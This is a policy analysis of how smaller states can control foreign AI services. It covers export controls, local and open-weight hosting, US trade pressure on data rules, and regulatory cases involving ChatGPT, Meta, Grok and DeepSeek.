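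Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's possible reply that access could eventually give away the technology, because foreign companies can use distillation, which means training their own models on an American model's answers. The essay finds this reply weak because, under the export rules, giving a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it.

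The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the authority plausible because a model's answers could themselves be controlled information if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not mention particular answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it.

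These doubts mainly concern people abroad who use a model on American servers. Running Fable 5 in Stockholm requires a copy of the weights in Sweden, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law. The Commerce Department's letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A government that persuades an American company to install its model locally may therefore strengthen Washington's legal claim over the service.

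### What does local hosting still help with?

A country can gain a good deal from local hosting even if it can't stop the provider's home state from intervening. Its inspectors can examine logs, question engineers and check whether staff abroad have been opening files, as TikTok's staff in China did. Its judges can give orders to a manager who lives in the country and to a company whose equipment could be seized. Brazilian police arrested a Facebook executive in 2016 but still didn't get the messages they wanted. A judge has a better chance of getting records if they exist and are stored on a local machine.

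Hosting a model locally also protects against more ordinary interruptions. The model can keep running when an undersea cable fails, as long as the service doesn't depend on systems abroad for tasks such as checking passwords. If the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Privacy Framework, a hospital that already kept its patients' data in Europe would have less to change.

Some providers also promise to resist orders from their home government. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. These measures might delay a shutdown, but Microsoft did not promise to disobey an order that the courts upheld.

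The June suspension was also limited. It lasted less than three weeks and affected models that were three days old, which American customers lost too. A company using an older Claude model in Frankfurt would have noticed nothing. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right about the motive, but the British request failed even though Britain was not the target, so a smaller state can't rely on Washington's goodwill to keep a service running.

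### Can a country run an open-weight model instead?

An organisation that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without the developer's cooperation. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, says this is one reason customers outside the United States are turning to open models, and argues that the June order made these models more attractive.

A country that loses access to a closed model may no longer have to fall back on a much weaker one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as evidence that open-weight models can quickly narrow the gap to the best closed ones. They add that the gap in cybersecurity was still significant.

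The British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3's hacking abilities in the month of its release. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the results suggest. A hospital using a model to summarise patients' letters may not notice this gap.

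The largest open models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. A single copy therefore needs at least 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, plus more memory to handle users' requests. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country would need tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars to run capable models for its government and critical services. Many of the chips would be American designs that need an American export licence. Washington could refuse to license more, but the chips already in the country would keep working until they wore out.

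The supply of new open models also depends on foreign governments. The strongest open models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future versions, for instance if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that Beijing would need only short additions to its 2023 rules to control who receives a finished model and whether the weights may leave China. These are predictions, not evidence of a ban. According to reports in July 2026, the United States was also considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models.

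Neither government could easily recall weights that people had already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own lawfully obtained copies and the machines to run them. But if new releases stopped while closed models continued to improve, those copies would fall further behind every year. Running a model locally also would not change any political bias trained into its weights.

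| Arrangement | Can the provider's home state demand stored data? | Can it stop the service? |
|---|---|---|
| American model on an American company's machines in the country | Yes, through the CLOUD Act | Yes, as in June 2026 |
| American model in a locally owned data centre | Yes, if the American company controls the data | Yes |
| Open-weight model on an American cloud in the country | Yes, from the cloud company | It could stop the cloud company, but the customer could move the weights |
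| Open-weight model on locally owned machines | Not through a foreign provider | No, but it could restrict new versions, and the United States could restrict new chips |

An open-weight model lowers L, the harm a state suffers when a provider leaves, only for organisations that have installed the model and tested it on their own work. A ministry that has only saved a copy of the weights would still need months to buy chips and train staff, and the foreign provider would know that.

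## What does it cost a smaller country to enforce these rules?

A country that could easily switch to another model may still hesitate to enforce its data rules, because the provider's home state can retaliate against the country's exports. The harm from retaliation is part of L, the loss a state suffers by carrying out its threat, and it can affect carmakers or clothing factories that have nothing to do with AI. Enforcement may also leave residents without a service or waiting longer for it, and local firms may pay more to store and process data.

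### What the United States treats as a trade barrier

In February 2026 the State Department told American diplomats to lobby against foreign rules on how American technology companies handle data, according to *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CP24. Reuters saw the cable, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio had signed, but the State Department did not respond to its questions. The cable criticised data localisation mandates and cited the GDPR as an example of excessive restrictions. It also asked diplomats to track new proposals and promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which grew out of the certification scheme that Japan, to win EU adequacy, had to exclude for European data.

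The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade deals, also publishes a yearly list of foreign trade barriers. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, went through the data rules in the March 2026 edition. Geist (2026), in *The Global Battle for Data Control*, counts more than 30 countries and finds that references to cloud services and data localisation rose by about half in a year. They include many smaller states:

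| State | Rule on the American list |
|---|---|
| Bolivia | Public bodies must store non-public data in the country by 2030 |
| Colombia | Bidders for public cloud contracts get extra points for local data centres |
| Kenya | Localisation duties for critical information infrastructure, including cloud companies |
| Panama | Sensitive government data must stay in the country |
| Serbia | State registries must stay in the country |
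| South Korea | Cloud security certification requires local systems and staff |
| Switzerland | Personal data may go only to countries with adequate protection |
| UAE | Limits on sending health data abroad |

Switzerland does not require companies to keep data in the country, so its place on the list shows that Washington also objects to ordinary transfer rules. Geist criticises USTR for treating security measures and protectionism alike, and for ignoring the CLOUD Act, which prompted some of the rules.

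Being on the list carries no penalty, but Melinda St. Louis of Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the administration's trade policy, argues that it serves as a target list for later negotiations. Her *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (2026) counts 34 jurisdictions with laws on cross-border data, up from 27 a year earlier. The CCIA (2026), an American technology industry group, welcomed the report containing the list.

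Rwanda's strict storage law is missing from Geist's account. According to USTR (2026), the office gathers information from embassies, other agencies and public comments. Companies may not bother to complain about a market as small as Rwanda's, so a very small state may face less trade pressure. Its small market also gives it little leverage over providers.

### The Coupang petition

South Korea has faced the more direct threat of US tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The law allows the US Trade Representative to impose tariffs on a country whose conduct it finds unreasonable or discriminatory and harmful to American commerce. The conduct need not break a treaty, and the tariffs can fall on goods unrelated to the dispute.

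Two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Altimeter, filed a *Petition for Relief Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) on 22 January 2026. They held more than $1.5 billion of shares in Coupang, an American company that runs South Korea's largest online shop. Coupang had discovered in November 2025 that a former employee had taken customer data. The investors said the data came from only about 3,000 accounts and that more than a dozen Korean agencies had used the incident as a pretext to investigate the company. They asked for tariffs on Korean goods, restrictions on Korean services and detailed promises of fair treatment.

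The petition cited South Korea's data localisation requirements and limits on location data as examples of bias against American technology companies, but its main complaint was the treatment of Coupang. It used the Kakao Pay case as evidence that Korean companies are treated leniently, and attached *Kakao Pay and Apple fined 8.3 billion won for sharing user data* (Yun, 2025) as an exhibit. But that article reports that the regulator fined Apple, an American company, less than half as much as Kakao Pay. The petition put Kakao Pay's combined fines at about $15 million. This seems to include a separate fine on its parent company, Kakao, for leaking chat users' data, because the petition also cites an article about that fine.

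USTR never ruled on the petition. Greenoaks (2026) announced the petition's withdrawal on 9 March, saying that USTR expected to open broader investigations that would make it redundant. The investors kept open a possible claim under the US–Korea trade agreement.

In June, South Korea fined Coupang a record 625 billion won ($403 million) over a breach that affected millions of customers (Kim, 2026, *South Korea disputes US congressional report claiming discrimination against Seattle-based Coupang*). A US House committee accused Korean antitrust officials of harassment, which Seoul denied. In August, Senator Moreno's office (2026) asked USTR to investigate and prepare countermeasures, though it accepted that the breach might deserve "even-handed enforcement". By September, the dispute was complicating talks about South Korea's promised $350 billion of investment in the United States (Lee, 2026,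 *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks*).

In November, a White House official told Fox News that the fine broke a promise between the United States and South Korea, the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported. The American government left Coupang out of its proposed tariffs over Korean overproduction. But it was still considering a separate Section 301 investigation of South Korea's digital rules, according to *美 관세안서 쿠팡 빠졌지만…디지털 규제 301조 조사 불씨 여전* (김, 2026).

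Even a small US tariff could cost South Korea more than the Coupang fine brings in. South Korea sells the United States more than $120 billion of goods a year, so one extra percentage point would add about $1.2 billion in annual duties, three times the fine. American importers would pay part of that. Kenya sells the United States less than $1 billion of goods a year, so the same increase would add under $10 million. But many of those goods are clothing, and a large tariff could close factories.

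The threats did not stop South Korea's regulators from fining Coupang, and the maximum privacy fine rose in September. South Korea conceded more on a specific American request. In November 2025 it promised Washington that it would ease transfers of data abroad, including location data. Three months later it approved Google's map export and dropped its demand for a local data centre.

### What trade agreements still allow

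A trade agreement can limit data rules without a new threat each time, because its members have already promised not to adopt them. The strictest text is in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA). Under Article 19.11, no member may "prohibit or restrict the cross-border transfer of information, including personal information" for a company's business. Article 19.12 bars members from requiring companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business.

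A government can defend a transfer restriction under Article 19.11 if the restriction is necessary for a legitimate public aim, does not discriminate arbitrarily and goes no further than necessary. If Mexico barred private clinics from sending patients' records to American AI companies, the United States could argue that contracts and encryption would protect patients with less disruption to trade. Mexico would then have to show that they would not.

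Article 19.12 has no such exception, although the agreement's general exceptions still apply. The digital trade chapter also excludes government procurement and data held by governments. Canada's proposal to keep government cloud data in the country therefore probably falls outside the chapter, but USTR still lists it as a trade barrier, so complying with a treaty may not end trade pressure.

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which includes Japan, Vietnam, Peru and nine other countries but not the United States, has similar rules. It lets governments defend localisation mandates, as well as transfer restrictions, on public policy grounds. Both agreements give governments more freedom over financial data.

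The American deals of 2025–26 have shorter and vaguer data clauses. By March 2026 the United States had signed them with nine partners, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Bangladesh and Ecuador, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026). Malaysia must ensure that business data can move "across trusted borders, with appropriate protections". Indonesia accepted much the same duty on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Cambodia's clause does not mention protections.

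| Agreement | Duty on transfers | Main room left for privacy rules |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA | Members may not restrict them | Restrictions that pass a strict necessity test |
| CPTPP | Members must allow them | Restrictions, including local storage, that pass a similar test |
| EU–New Zealand | Members may not impose listed kinds of localisation | Each side keeps the privacy safeguards it considers appropriate |
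| US deals with Malaysia and Indonesia | The partner must ensure them across "trusted borders" | "Appropriate protections" |

The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, published the fullest criticism of these clauses, although the paper does not state the Centre's institutional view. In *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026) argue that even a law like the GDPR would break the USMCA's transfer rule, leaving a government to rely on a weak exception. They say that governments relying on similar wording at the World Trade Organization failed in 46 of 48 attempts. That record is discouraging, but it covers only disputes that reached a ruling, and few of them concerned data.

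Critics' stronger objection is that the recent deals bind only one side. Malaysia and Cambodia promised to let data flow, and the United States made no equivalent promise. It has barred sales of Americans' sensitive data to China and other countries, and it requires contractors to keep defence data at home.

Supporters of open data flows argue that restrictions hurt small firms most. In testimony to the US House Ways and Means Committee, Cory says that digital trade lets small companies sell abroad and use cloud services without building their own systems, while localisation mandates raise the cost of entry. The State Department also says in its cable that local storage can help governments censor and watch their citizens. Russia's demands on Facebook illustrate that danger, but a Swiss rule about adequate protection does not create it.

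The African Union's 2022 data policy framework generally discourages localisation but accepts it for specific kinds of sensitive data after public consultation, as Rangel and colleagues describe.

### Has any state dropped a rule?

El Salvador used to require companies to store credit histories on their own premises, but in 2025 it allowed cloud storage after American officials raised the matter in trade talks. Geist, who says the US Trade Representative presents this as a success, expects Washington to repeat the approach. The rule was narrow, and Salvadoran lenders may have wanted cheaper storage too.

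In July 2025 Indonesia promised to recognise the United States as providing adequate data protection, according to the Jakarta law firm ABNR's *The Data Deal*. In doing so it gave up something potentially more valuable, since the EU had obtained American concessions by withholding the same recognition. Indonesia made the promise while its regulation on how to judge adequacy was still pending, and the United States did not have to change its privacy law. Rianto, in *Between Trade and Trust*, urges Indonesia to seek a reciprocal and enforceable privacy framework in the long term.

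Indonesian officials deny that they have given up control. A spokesperson told Antara, the state news agency, that transfers under the deal remain subject to the country's privacy law. In May 2026 the communications minister told lawmakers that the government would not hand population data to Washington (Oktafian, 2026, *Communications Ministry denies sharing citizens' data with US*). Even if both statements are true, the deal could make the law less useful against an American AI company. If Indonesia must treat American data protection as adequate, its regulator can no longer object to a transfer on the grounds that American law protects the data too weakly.

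The promises may also outlast the threat that produced them. By April 2026 the US Supreme Court had ruled the tariffs behind these deals illegal. The administration can still impose tariffs under Section 301, but it must investigate first, which gives a smaller state more time to respond.

### Which AI services have companies held back?

In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta paused and said it could not yet launch its AI assistant in Europe. It introduced a more limited version there almost a year later, in March 2025.

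Brazil had a shorter wait for Meta's AI assistant. In July 2024 the country's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and Meta switched off its generative AI tools there for a few months. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier to object to the training. The assistant reached Brazil in October.

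Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023, after the Irish regulator said the company had not explained how it protected users' privacy. Google released Bard there a month later with more privacy controls.

These disputes concerned training, notices and legal grounds for using data, and none depended on a transfer rule. South Korea's map export rule is the clearest case of a data export restriction limiting a service, in this case Google's driving directions. Companies have a reason to blame regulators for delays caused by translation or testing, so their explanations are weak evidence of why a service was delayed.

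When ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in 2023, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time.

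The recovery suggests that a short ban does little harm when people can evade it, although evasion makes the ban less effective. The study measured coding activity on one website, so it provides little evidence about hospitals or schools. AI has also become far more capable and more deeply built into work since 2023, so a similar loss of access would probably do more damage now.

### What do local firms pay?

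The best-known estimates of the cost of localisation are much larger, but they come from organisations that oppose it. In *The Costs of Data Localisation*, Bauer, Lee-Makiyama and colleagues (2014) estimated that data rules enacted or proposed at the time would reduce economic output by 1.7% in Vietnam, 0.5% in Indonesia and 0.4% in South Korea. They worked for the European Centre for International Political Economy, a free-trade think tank whose core funding comes from a Swedish free-enterprise foundation.

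The study first estimated how much the rules would lower productivity in industries that depend on data, then fed those losses into a model of world trade. The rules included privacy and security requirements as well as local storage, so the figures overstate the cost of localisation alone. The results also depend heavily on the initial productivity estimates, because the trade model mostly spreads the assumed losses through the economy.

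A 2021 study by Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington used past data to estimate the cost of data restrictions. It scored countries on how far they restrict data and found that a one-point rise in the score was associated with a 7% fall in trade over five years, a 2.9% loss of productivity and a 1.5% rise in prices in industries that rely on data. Governments that restrict data may adopt other policies that harm trade at the same time, so those policies may have caused some of these changes.

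Rangel and colleagues point out that large technology companies help fund the foundation. They also note that the foundation counted only 144 data restrictions, while 769 potentially restrictive measures on iron and steel were recorded between 2009 and 2021, and that iron and steel exports were still worth $170 billion more in 2021 than in 2017. The comparison does not show that data rules cost little, because a single measure can have a large effect and high steel prices inflated the value of exports in 2021.

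Neither estimate covers today's AI services, so regional prices are a better guide to their cost. Leading providers charge 10% more for regional processing. If a small country's firms spent $50 million a year on foreign models, a rule requiring regional processing would cost them up to $5 million more a year. If no suitable region existed, they would have to choose an open-weight model, a weaker local service or no AI at all.

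Paperwork costs small firms proportionally more. Suppose a lawyer charges $2,000 to assess the risks of sending data to a foreign provider. This adds 0.2% to the costs of a bank that spends $1 million a year on the provider's model, but 40% to those of a clinic that spends $5,000. A regulator could lower that cost by publishing one assessment of each major provider for every firm to use.

### Does acting as a group help?

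Countries that act as a group offer providers a more valuable market and share the cost of enforcement, but they can still face trade pressure. In July 2026 President Trump said the United States would investigate the EU over fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. The EU can at least respond with a common trade policy. A law in force since December 2023 lets it impose joint countermeasures when another country uses trade to force a policy change.

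The members of ASEAN, Southeast Asia's regional association, have no common tariff to bargain with. Indonesia, Malaysia and Cambodia each signed their own deal with Washington. If a government holds out, its exporters can lose business to a neighbour that has already agreed.

Joint inquiries are politically easier because they do not require a shared trade policy. In August 2023, 12 data protection authorities, including those of Canada, Morocco and Colombia, published common expectations on scraping and sent them to large social media companies. The companies engaged with the authorities, which issued further guidance in 2024. The authorities could not impose a joint fine. But sharing technical findings means each authority needs fewer specialists, and a joint set of questions is harder for a company to dismiss as discrimination by one country.

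A shared rule on where data may go could also make compliance worthwhile for a provider. In the earlier example, a provider needed about 104,000 subscribers to justify $5 million a year in fixed costs for regional computation. Three neighbouring countries with 40,000 subscribers each would fall short individually. If each accepted computation in any of the three, the provider could serve all 120,000 subscribers from one site and would gain by complying.

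Hungary already has a limited version of such a rule, which lets some critical services, including energy and health, host their systems in other EU countries. The two countries without the data centre would have to rely on the third country's courts and police to protect their residents' data.

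## Have other kinds of rules changed foreign AI services more?

Several governments have changed foreign AI services without using a data transfer rule. Italy suspended ChatGPT over its privacy notices, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked another chatbot over sexual images. If laws like these can change a service as much as a transfer rule can, a smaller state has less reason to risk American tariffs by restricting transfers.

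### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later Italy's Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made the chatbot unavailable in Italy. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the Garante's two main grounds were that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and that it lacked an adequate legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models.

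On 11 April, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the conditions for lifting the ban. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice and stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It had to let people object to that training, including people who had never used ChatGPT. It also had to let anyone ask it to correct false statements about them, or to erase them if correction was technically impossible. People signing up from Italy had to declare that they were adults.

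OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the ban. The new form for opting out of training was open to all European users, and some of the new information reached people outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). Only Italians saw the "welcome back" page with links to the new notices.

The Garante did not use a transfer rule, and probably could not have, because OpenAI collected Italians' chats directly.

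OpenAI had started selling subscriptions two months earlier, so it had some revenue to protect. Other European authorities were also opening investigations, and the forms built for Italy could help OpenAI respond to them. The Garante had also asked for a system to verify users' ages and an information campaign in the Italian media, which were more expensive and had later deadlines. It later accused OpenAI of providing neither.

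Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with more, including an age verification system within weeks. But OpenAI had only added a question about age, which a child could answer falsely. The article also argues that European pressure led OpenAI to establish a European presence. The Garante's order can't have prompted that step, because OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban.

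### Why the €15 million fine fell

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the court annulled the whole decision.

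The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), depended on which authority could punish OpenAI. Ireland's DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as the firm's European establishment on 15 February 2024, which made the DPC the lead authority. The Garante had sent Ireland only the continuing breaches, and argued that it could still punish those that had ended by that date. The judge disagreed, because the EDPB had advised in 2019 that an unfinished case should move to the new lead authority.

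The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) expects the DPC to take up the allegations. AI-Regulation's *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, because OpenAI's conduct at the launch ended before Ireland had any connection to it. By the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could get a national authority's fine annulled if it had opened a European subsidiary a month before the fine was issued. The Garante does not appear to have appealed.

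OpenAI's changes in 2023 did not depend on the fine. The GDPR still lets a national authority take urgent measures for up to three months against a company whose lead authority is in another country, which is longer than the Garante needed in 2023.

### Training on public posts in Brazil and Ireland

Meta changed its privacy policy on 26 June 2024 so that it could train AI on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered it to stop or face a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000). Meta asked the ANPD to lift the order, but the ANPD refused on 10 July because the company had given no dates for its proposed changes. The ANPD accepted a revised plan on 30 August.

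One of the ANPD's complaints was that Meta had treated Europeans better than Brazilians. Europeans had received emails and app notifications about the new policy, while Brazilians had to find it in Meta's privacy centre and go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* reports that Meta then agreed to notify users at least 30 days before training began, shorten the route to the form, open the form to non-users and replace details that identify people before training. The ANPD continued to bar Meta from using the data of under-18s.

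These changes applied to Brazilians, but Meta had already built something very similar for the EU, which made Brazil's demand easy to meet. The daily fine was trivial for Meta. The suspension itself probably mattered more, because Brazil had 102 million active Facebook users.

Meta switched off several AI tools in Brazil during the dispute, including one for making WhatsApp stickers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024). It is unclear whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' posts before the order, and the ANPD did not make it retrain anything.

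In a similar dispute in August 2024, Ireland's DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. But the DPC opened a new inquiry into Grok's training on European posts in April 2025, so the agreement may have covered less than it seemed to.

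### The blocking of Grok

At the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X on 3 January 2026 and to xAI on 8 January (Yusof, 2026, *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok*). Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. They were the first countries to block it (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*).

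On 14 January X announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, anywhere in the world. The company also said it would stop users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", the German broadcaster DW reported.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after a meeting with X's representatives (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026). Indonesia restored it on 1 February in return for a written commitment from X, and an official threatened to suspend it again if the ministry found violations (RTHK, *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026). xAI also told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market and exclude pornography completely (Arab News, *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s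 Grok chatbot*).

The two blocks lasted 12 and 22 days, and X announced its main changes within four days of the first. But Indonesia and Malaysia achieved less on their own than this timing suggests. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that California was investigating, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reported that other governments were demanding internal data or threatening to suspend X. X had also already restricted image editing to paying users.

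Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks on Grok were easy to evade because they worked through the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. People could switch to another domain name service or use a virtual private network, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*. Both governments left X itself running, which limited the disruption for their own citizens.

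The new limits also failed to block some images. In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) also reported. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that users had learned to describe what they wanted indirectly and that Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence that the new safeguards worked. Two American states sued Musk's companies over the images in November, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

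### Consumer law and DeepSeek's false answers

In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, began investigating whether DeepSeek properly warned users that its chatbot could invent facts. The chat window carried only a generic notice that the text was AI-generated and for reference. According to ECC-Net Italy's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations*, the AGCM also raised possible automated censorship, because DeepSeek answered a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 with "Let's talk about something else".

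The AGCM closed the case about six months later without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek made binding commitments (Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI ‘hallucination’* (2026)). DeepSeek agreed to display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and give users clearer information before they register. It also promised to invest in technology to reduce false answers, though the AGCM accepted that no available technology could prevent them entirely. The French company Mistral and a Turkish chatbot called Nova AI made similar commitments (AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026)). The companies had 120 days to comply before they risked fines, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

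DeepSeek negotiated with the AGCM, Italy's consumer protection authority, while a ban by the Garante, the country's privacy regulator, was still in force. Consumer law may have been the better tool, but the AGCM also asked for less. Adding a warning is easy, whereas the Garante wanted DeepSeek to accept that European privacy law applied to it. DeepSeek had also appointed an EU representative by then and may have become better at dealing with regulators.

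The warnings do not change how the model answers questions about Tiananmen, and the AGCM did not mention the subject when it announced the commitments. The promised investment could change the model's answers, but outsiders have no obvious way to check whether DeepSeek made it or whether it worked.

### Device bans, public contracts and local agents

Christakis and Raj report that Australia, Taiwan, Japan, Canada, Denmark and several other countries barred DeepSeek from government devices. A government can impose such a ban within days because it is instructing its own staff. The bans kept official documents off DeepSeek's servers, but there is no sign that the company changed its service in response. The chatbot was free, so the company lost little revenue when officials stopped using it.

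A government has more influence over a provider that wants to sell to it. Suppose a government offers to buy 70,000 chatbot subscriptions at $30 a month if the computation takes place in the country. The provider would receive $25.2 million a year, of which about $7.6 million would be profit at a 30% margin. Local computation would add about $7.5 million a year in costs: $2.5 million for regional processing at the usual 10% premium, and the $5 million assumed earlier for opening in a country. The profit from this one contract would just about cover those costs, and the government would not have to block any service.

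Public buyers can also demand terms unrelated to location. Amsterdam's city government wrote standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems, on matters such as audits and access to technical information. The European Commission later based its model clauses for buying AI on them. The clauses are voluntary, so they help only a buyer whose business the supplier cannot easily replace. Such terms also carry less legal risk than an economy-wide rule, because trade agreements often exempt government purchasing.

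South Korea's AI Basic Act requires large foreign providers to appoint a domestic agent, and requires companies to tell users when a service uses generative AI. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect in January 2026, so it is too early to know whether providers will do more than appoint a law firm as their agent.

### The cases compared

The table adds three transfer cases for comparison. "Data handling", "terms" and "behaviour" are the three levels of effect.

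| Case | Rule used | What changed | Where | Level | Time taken | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | General data protection law | Notices, training opt-out, age question | Mostly Europe; some changes only in Italy, others worldwide | Data handling, terms | 4 weeks | Opt-out yes; fine annulled |
| Brazil, Meta, 2024 | General data protection law | Advance notice, easier opt-out, no training on minors' data | Brazil | Data handling, terms | 8 weeks | No reversal known |
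| Ireland, X, 2024 | General data protection law | Halt to training Grok on Europeans' posts | EU | Data handling | About a month | Doubtful; new inquiry in 2025 |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Content rules | Limits on sexualised images of real people | Editing limit worldwide; generation limit where illegal | Behaviour | 12 to 22 days | Partly; users evaded the limits |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025–26 | Consumer law | Warnings in Italian, promise to reduce false answers | Italy | Terms; behaviour only as a promise | About 6 months | Unknown |
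| Several states, DeepSeek, 2025 | Rules for government devices | Nothing known in the service | — | None | Days to impose | — |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, 2026 | AI law | Duty to name an agent | South Korea | Terms | — | Too early to judge |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Transfer and general privacy rules | Consent, Korean notices, end of one data flow | South Korea; opt-out perhaps wider | Data handling, terms | 10 weeks | Partly; deletion unconfirmed |
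| South Korea, Alipay, 2025 | Transfer rule | Order to destroy a credit-scoring model | South Korea | The model itself | Unknown | Destruction unconfirmed |
| European Commission, Microsoft, 2024–25 | Transfer and general privacy rules | Contract limits on data use, recipients and disclosure | EU institutions | Data handling | 16 months | In force when the case closed |

Ten cases are too few to rank the rules, and nearly all of them drew attention because something had gone wrong. Several governments were usually pressing the same company at once. Authorities also asked for different things, and companies met easy demands faster under every kind of law.

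### What did transfer rules add?

In South Korea's case against DeepSeek, transfer rules added fairly little. The Korean notices and the age check resemble what Italy got from OpenAI under general privacy law. The transfer rule gave the regulator a clear ground for objecting to DeepSeek sending prompts to Volcano Engine, but general privacy rules could also support its objection that DeepSeek sent more than it needed to.

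Transfer rules added more in the Microsoft case, where the new contract's limits on recipient countries and on foreign governments' demands for data fall under transfer law. None of the other tools in the table deals directly with foreign government access. DeepSeek, for example, could add every warning the AGCM wanted and still keep Italians' chats in China.

Transfer rules also apply before anything has gone wrong. The Garante had to single out ChatGPT and act against it, whereas a hospital that exports data must check its supplier each time it buys an AI service. Thousands of such customers can ask for regional hosting or better terms without a regulator opening a case. Providers sell regional hosting to organisations but not to consumers, as this explanation predicts.

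However, organisations also spend more than consumers, and some want local hosting for reasons other than transfer rules. The rules probably strengthened demand for it, but nobody has measured by how much.

Contract terms that customers negotiate may last longer than promises made to a ministry. A hospital that pays for European processing has a contract it can enforce, whereas Indonesia's main remedy against X is to block Grok again. But the hospital has to notice a breach first, and it can't see where its requests are processed.
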